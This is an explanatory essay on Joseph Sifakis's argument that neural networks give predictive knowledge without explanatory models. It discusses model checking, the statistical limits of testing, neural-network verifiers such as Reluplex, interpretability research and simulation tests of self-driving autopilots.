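# Joseph Sifakis on the limits of machine-learned knowledge and explainability

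## Sifakis's background and the two kinds of knowledge he contrasts

Joseph Sifakis is a Greek-born French computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for his work on model checking. In model checking, a computer goes through the possible states of a design and either proves that the design has a required property or finds a case where it fails. Sifakis stopped working on model checking at the end of the 1990s. For about the past ten years he has worked on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, and he has criticised the way AI companies vouch for their products. His criticism starts from the claim that a neural network yields knowledge that works in practice but comes without a model to explain why. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted on data, rather than on written rules. Sifakis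 argues that engineers can only test such a network, that tests cannot give the assurance critical uses need, and that people and companies must therefore remain responsible.

Sifakis's career explains much about the standards he sets. Born in Heraklion in 1946, he trained as an electrical engineer in Athens and left for Grenoble in August 1970, during the colonels' dictatorship, on a passport valid for three months. He told Calude (2019), in *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*, that he went there to study physics, saw his first computer and changed subject the same year. His 1979 state doctorate laid out the theory of model checking. The jury thought it elegant but doubted that anyone could use it. In 1993 he founded Verimag, a Grenoble laboratory whose early partners included the company that became Airbus. Those partners wanted guarantees for software that would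 fly aircraft.

Sifakis's turn to autonomy led to a book, *Understanding and Changing the World* (Sifakis, 2022), which sets out a theory of knowledge and then uses it to compare human and machine intelligence. One section is titled "A New Kind of Knowledge-Prediction Without Understanding". The book came out some months before ChatGPT, so the idea is not a reaction to chatbots.

### Verification and testing

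Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Verification means proving, from a model of the system, that it has a property in all its possible behaviours. A controller for two traffic lights where a main road crosses a side road illustrates the difference. If we ignore amber, each light is red or green, so there are four states.

| State | Main road | Side road | What can follow |
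|---|---|---|---|
| RR | red | red | GR or RG |
| GR | green | red | RR |
| RG | red | green | RR |
| GG | green | green | RR |

The controller starts in RR. From there it can go to GR or RG, and from either of those only back to RR. A model checker follows every step until it finds no new states, and it reaches only RR, GR and RG. Because GG is not among them, this proves "never both green" for every run of the controller, however long.

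An engineer could also test the same controller by watching it for a week. Seeing thousands of changes and no double green would be encouraging, but she would learn only about the changes that happened. Suppose the programmer had left in a fault that makes the controller jump from GR to GG if a car reaches the side road at the instant the main road's timer runs out. A week of watching could easily miss that instant, but a faithful model of the program would contain the jump, and the checker would report the path RR, GR, GG. Sifakis (2023) makes the general point in *Testing System Intelligence* that verification can establish a claim about all states of a system, while a test can only refute such a claim.

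His jury saw two limits to this kind of proof. First, it applies only to the model, so it may not hold for a real system that differs from the model. One examiner told him that finite-state programs do not exist, and Sifakis agrees that the man was right. Second, the number of states doubles with every extra on-off component. Fourteen components already give 16,384 states, and Sifakis told Calude that his group's first tool could handle only about 20,000. Faster machines and better abstractions raised that limit considerably, but by the mid-1990s he had concluded that verification alone was "somehow hopeless" for complex systems, and he turned to design rules that make a system correct by construction. He therefore does not hold AI to the standard of proving everything after the fact, which he gave up for ordinary software thirty years ago.

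On the 2026 podcast episode Decoded's *The Man Who Proved Systems Could Be Trusted*, Sifakis says model checking entered industry because of an embarrassing fault in Intel's 1994 Pentium processor. He describes the fault as intermittent and very hard to reproduce in tests. By his account, Intel had its reputation and a lot of money at stake, so it invested heavily in the first industrial-scale technology based on model checking, and NASA, IBM and Microsoft followed. Sifakis speaks as an inventor of the method from outside Intel, and he adds that the company never told him what it achieved. His description of the fault as intermittent is a little misleading, because the chip got certain rare divisions wrong in the same way every time, a kind of error that sampling tends to miss.

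Verification is expensive, and few programs justify it. On Decoded, Sifakis sorted systems by how often they may fail. A flight controller must stay below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of flight, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. For rockets, even those carrying astronauts, he gives 10⁻⁶, or one failure in about 114 years. Ordinary "best effort" software, such as a phone's, gets 10⁻⁴, or one failure about every fourteen months, and a restart usually fixes it. He says that making a system ten times as reliable can cost a thousand times as much. That ratio can't hold across the whole range, since the five tenfold steps from phone to flight controller would multiply the cost by 10¹⁵, but it conveys how steeply cost rises with reliability. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) asks for about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour in safety-critical autonomous systems, a level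 he considers currently impossible to reach with AI components.

### Empirical and scientific knowledge

Sifakis uses the word "knowledge" broadly. The publisher's description of *Understanding and Changing the World* defines it as truthful and useful information. A summary of one of his lectures by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) counts physics, engineering, the social sciences and cooking as domains of knowledge, with mathematics and logic supplying the models for all of them. Sifakis says outright that neural networks produce knowledge, but he disputes what grade of knowledge it is.

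For Sifakis, empirical knowledge comes from observations or data and works in practice without a model that explains why. Scientific knowledge takes the form of an explicit model whose consequences people can derive and check. In *AI*, slides for a Vienna conference in November 2023, Sifakis (2023) places neural networks on the empirical side, calling them "artifacts, not models". He takes a model to be something that represents another thing and lets people reason about it. A trained network itself needs such a model, and he holds that nobody can yet extract one from a network of practical size.

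Both kinds of knowledge rest on data, since physicists also check Newton's laws by measurement, as Sifakis notes. They differ in what a person can do with the result.

A falling stone makes this concrete (the illustration is not one of Sifakis's own). Someone who knows no physics drops a stone from various heights between 1 and 10 m on Earth and times it. It takes 0.45 s from 1 m, 1.01 s from 5 m and 1.43 s from 10 m. The parabola through those three points, with height h in metres and time t in seconds, is

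t ≈ 0.281 + 0.177h − 0.00621h²

This curve predicts the fall time to within about 0.03 s for drops between 1 and 10 m, which is good enough for most purposes. For a 40 m drop it gives −2.6 s, which is impossible.

The law of free fall is t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. It follows from the single assumption that the stone gains speed at the steady rate g, which means it falls ½gt² in t seconds. For 10 m the law gives 1.43 s, the same as the stopwatch, and for 40 m it gives 2.86 s. With the Moon's g of 1.62 m/s², it gives 3.51 s for a 10 m drop, without anyone having to time a stone there.

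A better curve-fitter might have tried t = 0.45√h, which matches all the measurements and also works at 40 m. But the 0.45 comes only from the data, and nothing in the formula connects it to gravity. On the Moon, the formula would be wrong by a factor of almost two and a half, with no warning. The law also fails in some cases, since it leaves out air resistance and a feather falls far more slowly than it predicts. But its derivation states that assumption explicitly, so an engineer can tell in advance where to stop relying on the result. For someone who has to certify an aircraft, knowing those limits may matter more than the prediction itself.

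### Fast and slow thinking

Sifakis often explains the contrast using the two systems of human thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, and people use it to walk, speak or play the piano, which they do well without being able to explain how. Slow thinking is conscious and takes effort, and it produces mathematics, science and engineering. In *AI*, slides for a July summit in Vienna, Sifakis (2023) pairs neural networks with fast thinking and conventional computers with slow thinking. A conventional computer executes an algorithm that a person can follow step by step. A neural network separates cats from dogs much as a child does, after seeing many of both, and neither can state the rule. The two traditions of AI research differ in the same way, since symbolic AI works with explicit rules, logic and programs,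 while connectionist AI works with neural networks.

Sifakis's distinction is more helpful for describing how the two kinds of machine reach an answer than for describing what a neural network can produce. A network can write a program or a mathematical proof, which a conventional checker can then examine line by line. The proof is explicit, model-based knowledge by Sifakis's definition, even though the process that found it remains opaque. His distinction therefore has to apply to what people end up relying on. The network's opacity hardly matters if they rely on the checked proof, but it matters a great deal if they rely on the network's next output.

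His favourite example of the gap is a stop sign partly covered with snow. He argues that a human driver recognises it because the image fits the driver's existing concept of a stop sign, which includes its size, colour and position. In 2023 he wrote that a neural network must be trained to recognise stop signs in all weather conditions. He was still using the example in 2026, with fog and graffiti as well as snow.

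Taken literally, the claim about networks is too strong. Developers don't train a network on every possible snowfall; it generalises from a sample of images, and the open question in each case is how far outside that sample it stays accurate. Sifakis has also softened his view of machine perception. In September 2026 he credited machine learning with interpreting images, speech and text at "near-human proficiency", which is hard to reconcile with the snowy sign example. Even without its prediction about performance, the example shows a difference in justification. The driver can explain why snow makes no difference (the sign is still red, eight-sided and standing at the junction), whereas the network's developer can offer a record of how often it coped with snow. That record may well be excellent, but it is the same kind of evidence as the stopwatch readings between 1 and 10 m.

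### Forecasting the weather without meteorology

Weather forecasting shows the same contrast. A traditional forecast computes the future state of the atmosphere from physical equations. Beisbart, a philosopher of science at the University of Bern, describes a different approach in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025). In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained neural networks on the state of four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, over a global grid. Given the values at two times, plus some data on terrain and sunlight, the networks predicted the values at the next two. An ensemble of 32 of these networks nearly matched one of the best conventional models, that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, although the researchers had built almost no meteorology into the networks. By 2024, a learned model from Price and colleagues was outperforming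 the traditional ones. In February 2025, the European Centre began running its own learned model, the AIFS, in daily operation alongside its physics-based system.

The predictions are good, but the people who use them may not understand why it will rain on Thursday. According to Beisbart, a forecaster understands this only if there is an explanation that is correct at least in the main, and the forecaster accepts it, has grounds for accepting it and can draw inferences from it. A trained network would have to contain such an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. They can hardly accept or use an explanation they cannot find, so most of the other conditions are not met.

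The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whom Beisbart discusses at length, disagrees. She argues that a model need not be simple or transparent to help people understand a phenomenon. Beisbart grants that scientists can probe a network and compare its outputs under different inputs to gather information that belongs in an explanation, even if the network does not provide the explanation itself. This seems right, and it is compatible with Sifakis's view. In the July 2023 slides, he calls such predictors "neural oracles" and allows that an explainable one could serve as the basis for a theory.

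He is less consistent about how to classify the knowledge they produce in the meantime. His 2023 slides present it as a new type, between scientific knowledge and implicit empirical knowledge. In *AI*, an article for the journal of the Greater Bay Area Science Forum, Sifakis (2026) uses weather forecasting and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as examples and states that such knowledge "will only be empirical". The earlier classification is more convincing, because a skilful ten-day global forecast is very different from a rule of thumb about red skies, even if neither comes with a derivation.

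Sifakis does not oppose the use of AI in science. He points out that useful theories involve a small number of concepts and parameters because people cannot keep track of many at once. This human limit means science has had the least success with phenomena that depend on hundreds of variables together, such as those in biology or the economy. Machines can find regularities there that no human would. But he worries about the prospect of a "parascience", his word in the 2026 article for knowledge that machines would both produce and apply, outside anyone's control. Limited understanding alone does not bring that about, since people can act sensibly on a forecast they could not have derived. The danger comes when conditions move outside the range of the data, as from the Earth to the Moon, and nobody involved is in a position to notice.

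In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Greek for "Artificial Intelligence"), the slides for a talk in Athens on 11 March 2026, Sifakis (2026) writes that AI can help with climate, resources and natural disasters by making them more predictable, but offers only limited understanding. He adds that people must keep control of the production of scientific knowledge, and that machines should work as their collaborators.

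## Why Sifakis says neural networks cannot be explained, and the replies

In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), Sifakis grants that engineers could in theory extract a mathematical model from a neural network. They know how the units connect and what function each unit computes, so they can follow any input through the layers to the output. He says this isn't feasible in practice because the functions are nonlinear and the structure is too complex. Explainability "based on rigorous behavioral models" therefore seems "currently out of reach", and testing is the only option left. This claim is about the tools available in 2023 and doesn't rule out that better tools could make such explanations possible.

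By September 2026, Sifakis no longer made this concession. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, he writes that because neural networks lack explainability, engineers can validate them only by testing. He calls such a system a black box whose internal structure nobody can meaningfully analyse. He does not discuss the programs that prove properties of neural networks, although his 2023 paper cited one, Reluplex.

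### What would count as an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a network may want quite different things, and a tiny network is enough to show this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use one with two units as their running example. Each unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. In the version here, one unit receives the input x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs:

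y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

This formula is the full calculation. A simpler model of the same behaviour is y = |x|, which keeps the size of a number and drops its sign. Someone might also ask why the network gave a particular output. For x = −3, the output is 3 because the first unit is off and the second is on.

Every neural network can be written out in full as arithmetic on its weights. Sifakis concedes this but doesn't accept it as an explanation, because nobody can reason with a formula that has a billion terms. He requires a model that is faithful for every input and compact enough to reason about, such as y = |x|. Explaining single outputs would not be enough, since an engineer certifying an aircraft has to know how it will behave on future flights.

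Sifakis does not always use "explain" in the same sense. In the 2026 paper, he also complains that a system "that cannot explain its decisions is not transparent", which asks for a reason for each decision. A perfect behavioural model would not necessarily provide those reasons. For example, a model checker can verify the traffic-light controller completely, but the controller still does not explain its decisions.

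### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU unit is either on or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to handle. The two-unit network computes y = x when only the first unit is on, y = −x when only the second is, and 0 when both are off. Checking these three cases proves that y never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

Each extra unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, some twenty billion times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same doubling limited Sifakis's first model checker.

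Real networks stay below this upper bound. For instance, the two units above can never both be on. With five inputs and six layers of 50 units, a geometric argument lowers the bound from 10⁹⁰ to about 10³⁸. Listing 10³⁸ cases is also infeasible, so a useful proof has to avoid listing them.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford, found a way to do that for networks of this size. Their networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which turned sensor readings into advice, with 45 networks that needed less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier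 certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient because a fault could lie between the simulated points.

The user states a property, and Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. It starts without deciding which units are on, repairs values that break a constraint, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a unit only when repairs keep failing. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, which often determines whether they are on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often determined all the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

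When another aircraft is directly ahead, the networks should never advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved two properties of this kind on all 42 networks tested. A third property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than 10³⁸. Reluplex also found violations, including of one property that failed on 35 networks, though the team later judged the behaviour acceptable. Because Reluplex rounds its arithmetic, Katz and colleagues do not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

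They agree with Sifakis that people cannot reason about large networks by hand, and they call the structure of such networks incomprehensible. But their program could still prove things about networks, because it works on the full calculation and doesn't need anyone to find the equivalent of y = |x| first. Sifakis argues in his 2026 paper that we can only test neural networks because we cannot explain them, but this does not follow for small networks with an exact specification.

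### What verifiers can handle now

Developers of programs that verify neural networks have competed in an annual contest since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision-avoidance advice meets set conditions |
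| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000–262,000 | A part's predicted remaining life stays within the expected range |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | A label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its inclusion in the contest does not mean that the tools can verify it in general. A problem set needed votes from at least half the teams to enter the main track, and neither VGGNet16 nor the vision transformers got enough. The transformers are the most similar to today's language models, but their designers had cut them down to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models have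 billions of parameters, far more than any network in the table. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". The contest ran again in Lisbon in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Size may not even be the worst obstacle. Proving that a label survives a change of 1/255 in each pixel value does not show that the label was right. Nor does it cover a stop sign under snow, which differs from the clean image by much more. To prove that a network recognises stop signs in general, someone would have to define mathematically which images show a stop sign, and nobody knows how to do that. (Anyone who did could probably manage without the network.)

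One of the 2025 problem sets partly gets around this by using a second network to generate camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four other numbers. The tools then try to prove that the estimated distance is about right for every image generated from a small range of those numbers. Such a proof covers only generated images, and real roads may look different, which is a long-standing problem with verifying a model instead of the system it represents.

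### Tracing a language model's steps

Interpretability researchers instead look for human-readable steps inside a trained network. One method is circuit tracing, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes. Researchers build a replacement for the language model in which only a few internal signals, or "features", are active at a time. For a given prompt, they draw a graph with arrows from the input words through the active features to the output. The weight of each arrow is the feature's activation multiplied by its influence on the next point, so a feature with an activation of 4 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 2.

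Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, applied the method to two-step questions about capitals. A typical example is naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the intermediate step is Texas and the answer is Austin. Normally a person has to sort the features into groups with a common meaning, which takes a lot of time. Patel and colleagues had a language model do this instead, and its groups included one for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

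That is good evidence that the model often does pass through something like "Texas". But the 97% is a success rate for finding one expected step in one kind of question, and is weak evidence of how much of the model's behaviour anyone can explain. Patel and colleagues also produced graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts for which they had no expected answer, and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention. They describe this as a simple proof of concept. The replacement model also only approximates the original. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of explanation, adds that even a verified circuit needs much more work before people can read it, and leaves open whether the circuit helps explain other outputs.

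Sifakis goes too far when he says that nobody can meaningfully analyse a network's internal structure. His 2023 wording is easier to defend, because circuit tracing gives only partial reasons for one output at a time, and he wants a model that also covers prompts nobody has tried yet.

### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's opacity limits what we can understand from it less than people suppose. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board soon separates into blocks. We can learn from this without knowing what programming language the simulation uses. But to learn why actual cities are segregated, we need evidence that people move for this reason.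 Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and it can help doctors understand skin lesions because medicine already knows a lot about how their appearance relates to the disease. Another, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 conditions. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network's predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions rather than the causes of disease. The last network predicts sexual orientation from faces, and given five photos of each person it reached accuracy scores of 91% for men and 83% for women. It detects grooming and the conventions of dating photos, and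 Sullivan concludes that we can learn nothing from it about the origins of sexual orientation.

The comparison shows that opacity can't be the only thing that matters, since it is the same in all three cases. But because none of the networks is transparent, we can't tell from the comparison how much more we would understand if they were. Looking inside a network can also help establish the link. Sullivan herself mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A map of the pixels the classifier relied on can expose this sort of flaw.

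Her argument also answers a different question from Sifakis's. She asks whether a network can help people understand the world. She accepts that opacity can prevent them from understanding how the network works. A doctor may learn something about moles from the melanoma network, but an engineer who has to certify it needs to know what it will do with the next photo. Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on darker skin because its developers trained it mainly on photos of white skin.

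Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, comes much closer to Sifakis. He borrows the idea of "knowing how" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that a witty person can make good jokes without being able to give a recipe for them. Gillies contrasts this with "knowledge with a rationale", which a wider theory explains and supports. For example, ancient people had countless observations confirming that night follows day within 24 hours, but the rule fails in the Arctic, and astronomy was needed to explain where and why. Gillies concludes that neural networks provide knowing how but in most cases no rationale.

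Gillies replies to Sullivan that the usual ways of reducing link uncertainty require a model that people can understand. In the 1960s Ancel Keys found a correlation of 0.84 between saturated fat in the diet and deaths from heart disease. To test whether genes explained it, he studied Japanese emigrants who ate an American diet and found that their rates of heart disease were close to those of other Americans. Other researchers worked out a mechanism in the arteries and ran a randomised trial. All of this depended on a hypothesis that someone could state. Gillies accepts that knowledge of the training data gives some support to an opaque network, and that explainable AI has had some success, but he thinks both usually fall short of a rationale.

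Unlike Sifakis, he is fairly comfortable with using knowledge that lacks a rationale, since we accept it from people all the time. He objects to using it where strange errors are dangerous, and for that reason he thought in 2024 that self-driving cars were unlikely to become a reality. Robotaxis now operate in several American cities, so companies can evidently deploy know-how without a rationale, whether or not they should.

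### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, Sifakis claimed that the knowledge neural networks produce will only be empirical. That may be true of weather forecasts, but as a general claim about what learning systems can produce, it was refuted that same year.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib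 communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent computer checks confirmed both versions.

Nobody can say in detail how Claude arrived at the argument, but this makes no difference to the theorem. Lean accepts or rejects each step by fixed logical rules, and it would have accepted the same lines from a person or a random generator. People still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a small job compared with reading the proof. So the result is scientific knowledge in Sifakis's sense. Model checking, his own method, gives proofs even though no person goes through all the states in a run, which answers the possible objection that no person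 can take in 17 million lines. Mathematicians may still have to read a lot of the proof to understand why the hypothesis is true, but that is a separate matter.

The proof's status does not carry over to Claude, whose skill at finding proofs is knowing how in Gillies's sense. A certificate for one theorem does not guarantee that Claude's next answer to a medical question will be right. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, explains that when people can check a network's suggestions independently, as in drug discovery, the check makes the result reliable and the network only speeds up the search. Safety-critical systems that act in real time leave no opportunity for such a check, so people have to assess the network itself. Scorzato argues that statistics alone are not enough for this and that people need a model they can interpret, which is very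 nearly Sifakis's position.

Sifakis's argument therefore still largely applies to networks whose outputs take effect before anyone can check them. For aircraft collision avoidance, engineers could instead use a network to write a program, verify the program, and install only the program on the aircraft. That is feasible for a rule with five numerical inputs, but not for recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write the specification that the program would have to meet.

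## What testing can establish about a neural network

For a network that recognises pedestrians, engineers have to fall back on testing. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis sets out what a rigorous test requires. S is the system under test, and C is the context it runs in, such as a simulator or a public road. Together they turn an input x into an output y:

y = C[S](x)

A success criterion P(x, y) is true when y is an acceptable response to x. For a car, x could be its starting position, speed and destination, y the path it drives, and P the condition that it never hits anything. A test generator picks the inputs, and an "oracle", which may be a program or a human expert, checks whether P holds for each input and its output. The oracle has access only to inputs and outputs, so this method can't test properties such as honesty, which depend on what a system knows.

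Two functions summarise a set of tests. The efficiency function, eff, measures how much of the relevant behaviour the tests exercise, from 0 to 1, which engineers usually call coverage. The score function, sc, uses the results to estimate how likely S is to satisfy P, and is often just the success rate. The traffic-light controller, for example, can take four steps. When both lights are red, it can turn either road's light green, and from either green it can return to both red. A test in which only the main road gets a green exercises two of the four steps, so eff is 0.5. If nothing goes wrong, the score is 1, even though the side road's green light was never tested.

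Sifakis's most important requirement is reproducibility. Two sets of tests with the same efficiency should give similar scores, within a margin that the theory supplies. Otherwise the conclusion about the network would depend on which tests someone chose.

With ordinary software, engineers can calculate test coverage from the program itself, for instance as the share of lines or branches that the tests have run. This doesn't work for neural networks, because a typical image classifier runs the same lines of code for every picture and only the numbers change. A single photo would achieve full line coverage. In his September 2026 paper, Sifakis writes that AI systems have no coverage criteria comparable to those for traditional software.

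### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for the oracle to notice, but enough to make the network get it wrong. Suppose we take 1,000 photos that a classifier labels correctly and alter each one until the classifier fails. A human judge sees the same cats and dogs in both sets, so the sets must have the same efficiency. Yet the original set scores 1 and the altered set scores 0, which breaks the reproducibility requirement. Sifakis allows that engineers could relax the requirement if they found statistical criteria for what causes these errors.

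Adversarial examples undermine testing less than they seem to, because whoever made the altered photos was searching for the network's mistakes. Photos drawn at random from one source still give similar scores. If a classifier labels 95% of that source's photos correctly, two random samples of 1,000 will usually score within about two percentage points of each other. Random sampling therefore still works, as long as the photos the network is given in use come from the same source as those in the test. Adversarial examples do show that human judgement of what counts as "the same picture" is a poor guide to test coverage, and that an average success rate offers no protection against an attacker.

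### How many hours a test would need

Sampling runs into a different limit when failures have to be very rare. Sifakis's target for safety-critical autonomous systems is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A system that fails exactly at the target rate has a 37% chance of getting through 10⁸ hours without a failure, so a clean run of that length proves little. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target, that chance has to fall to 5%:

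e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

One car would have to drive continuously for about 34,000 years, or 10,000 cars for 3.4 years. A single failure would extend the 10,000-car test to about 5.4 years. Strictly speaking, the hours count only for the software version tested, so testing would have to start over after a major update to the network.

Sifakis takes the underlying argument from Ricky Butler and George Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Random testing alone cannot show that any software, whether or not it is a neural network, has a failure rate low enough for life-critical use. Makers of flight controllers can add verification and tests guided by a model, but developers of large neural networks can't yet do either.

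The target is also far stricter than what society accepts from people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate of fatal crashes by human drivers in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is about 3 to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If "failure" means a fatal crash, Sifakis is asking for a machine more than thirty times as safe as a human driver. Showing that a machine is merely safer than a human would take much less driving.

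### Six kinds of evidence

Sifakis compares six cases to show how much testing can establish in each.

| System | What the tests should show | Who or what judges | Evidence, according to Sifakis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory holds | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | It meets its safety properties | Automated analysis | Conclusive |
| Human population | A vaccine works | Experts analysing clinical data | Statistical |
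| Image classifier | It tells cats from dogs | A person with clear criteria | Statistical, with a question mark |
| Simulated self-driving cars | They obey traffic rules | Automated analysis | Statistical, with a question mark |
| ChatGPT | Its answers fit the questions | A person with subjective criteria | None that is objective |

The first row is wrong. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicts from the pull of the known planets. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy from 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915 with a different theory of gravity. So Newton's theory had passed tests for well over a century and was still not exactly true. This is consistent with Sifakis's own principle that tests can only refute a universal claim. Having a model did help in another way, because its predictions were so precise that an error of about a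 hundredth of a degree per century revealed a problem.

The vaccine is a more useful comparison for AI. Nobody has a mathematical model of how a whole population responds to a vaccine, but Sifakis accepts clinical trial results because statisticians know how to draw a representative sample. By his account, then, good evidence does not require a model. He puts question marks against the classifier and the cars because he thinks nobody yet knows how to sample photos or driving situations properly.

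In 2026, Sifakis divided systems into "technical" and "non-technical" ones. In a technical system, a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs determines which outputs are correct. He counts conventional hardware and software, chess programs and autopilots as technical. A non-technical system has sensory or linguistic inputs and outputs, which somebody has to interpret. No formal rule leads from "What is the capital of France?" to "Paris", although people can settle a factual question like this without dispute. But he thinks the results of tests for bias or fairness have "no objective value".

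This division works better for tasks than for systems. A self-driving car's cameras provide sensory input, so the car counts as technical only if we start from the positions and speeds that its perception software computes. A language model counts as non-technical, but when it writes a proof in Lean, a strict mechanical oracle is available. Sifakis also goes too far in dismissing human judgement. Doctors in a vaccine trial interpret symptoms too, so researchers fix the criteria in advance and measure how often the doctors agree. Researchers can do the same when people rate a chatbot's answers for bias.

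### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

When testers can't cover every case, they often concentrate on the hardest ones, assuming that a system that can handle those can handle the rest. Sifakis calls a system "rational" only if it satisfies this assumption, among other conditions. In September 2026 he wrote that experiments had shown that AI driving agents are not rational, citing *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024).

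That study tested four open-source autopilots, Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL, in a simulator. Each had to merge at a yield sign, change lanes, and cross one junction with a yield sign and another with traffic lights. In most tests a second car was approaching on the other road or lane, and a third was on the road ahead. The team used each autopilot's braking and acceleration to work out when a safe way through existed, so that unavoidable crashes would not count against it. They then varied the distances to the other cars around the point where the autopilot should go instead of wait.

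Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect, such as a crash, a software failure or a broken traffic rule. The share ranged from 17% for merging to 50% for crossing at a yield sign.

Apollo sometimes failed when greater distances to the other cars should have made the task easier. In one set of tests, it was waiting at a merge while another car approached from 90 m away. Apollo joined the road safely when the car ahead was 5 to 30 m beyond the merge. When the car ahead was at least 90 m away, which left much more room, Apollo set off just as the approaching car reached the merging point, and hit that car's side in all eight tests.

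The 2024 paper does not give an overall rate for these reversals, but Li, Sifakis and colleagues do in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Among the same four autopilots, they count reversals only for Apollo's lane changes, in 3.9% of tests. This may be an undercount, because they seem to have classed the eight merging crashes as errors of transition between waiting and going. They also tested four "end-to-end" AI autopilots (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), which use learning for the whole driving task. Each failed easier cases after passing harder ones in one or two of the four situations, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3%.

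Worst-case testing works only if the rate is practically zero, so even a few per cent is too high. A tester who has seen a car pass with 30 m of room assumes that it will also pass with 90 m and doesn't test that case. If that assumption can fail, the tester has to try the easier cases as well, and there are far too many of them.

A system that passes a test may still fail if it starts from a situation that occurred during that test. Li and colleagues found that Apollo needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s during that stop, it needs another 20.4 m. But if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m, because its braking force depends on how long it has been braking as well as on its speed. In 2025, seven of the eight autopilots had this kind of inconsistency in braking, and all eight had it in acceleration.

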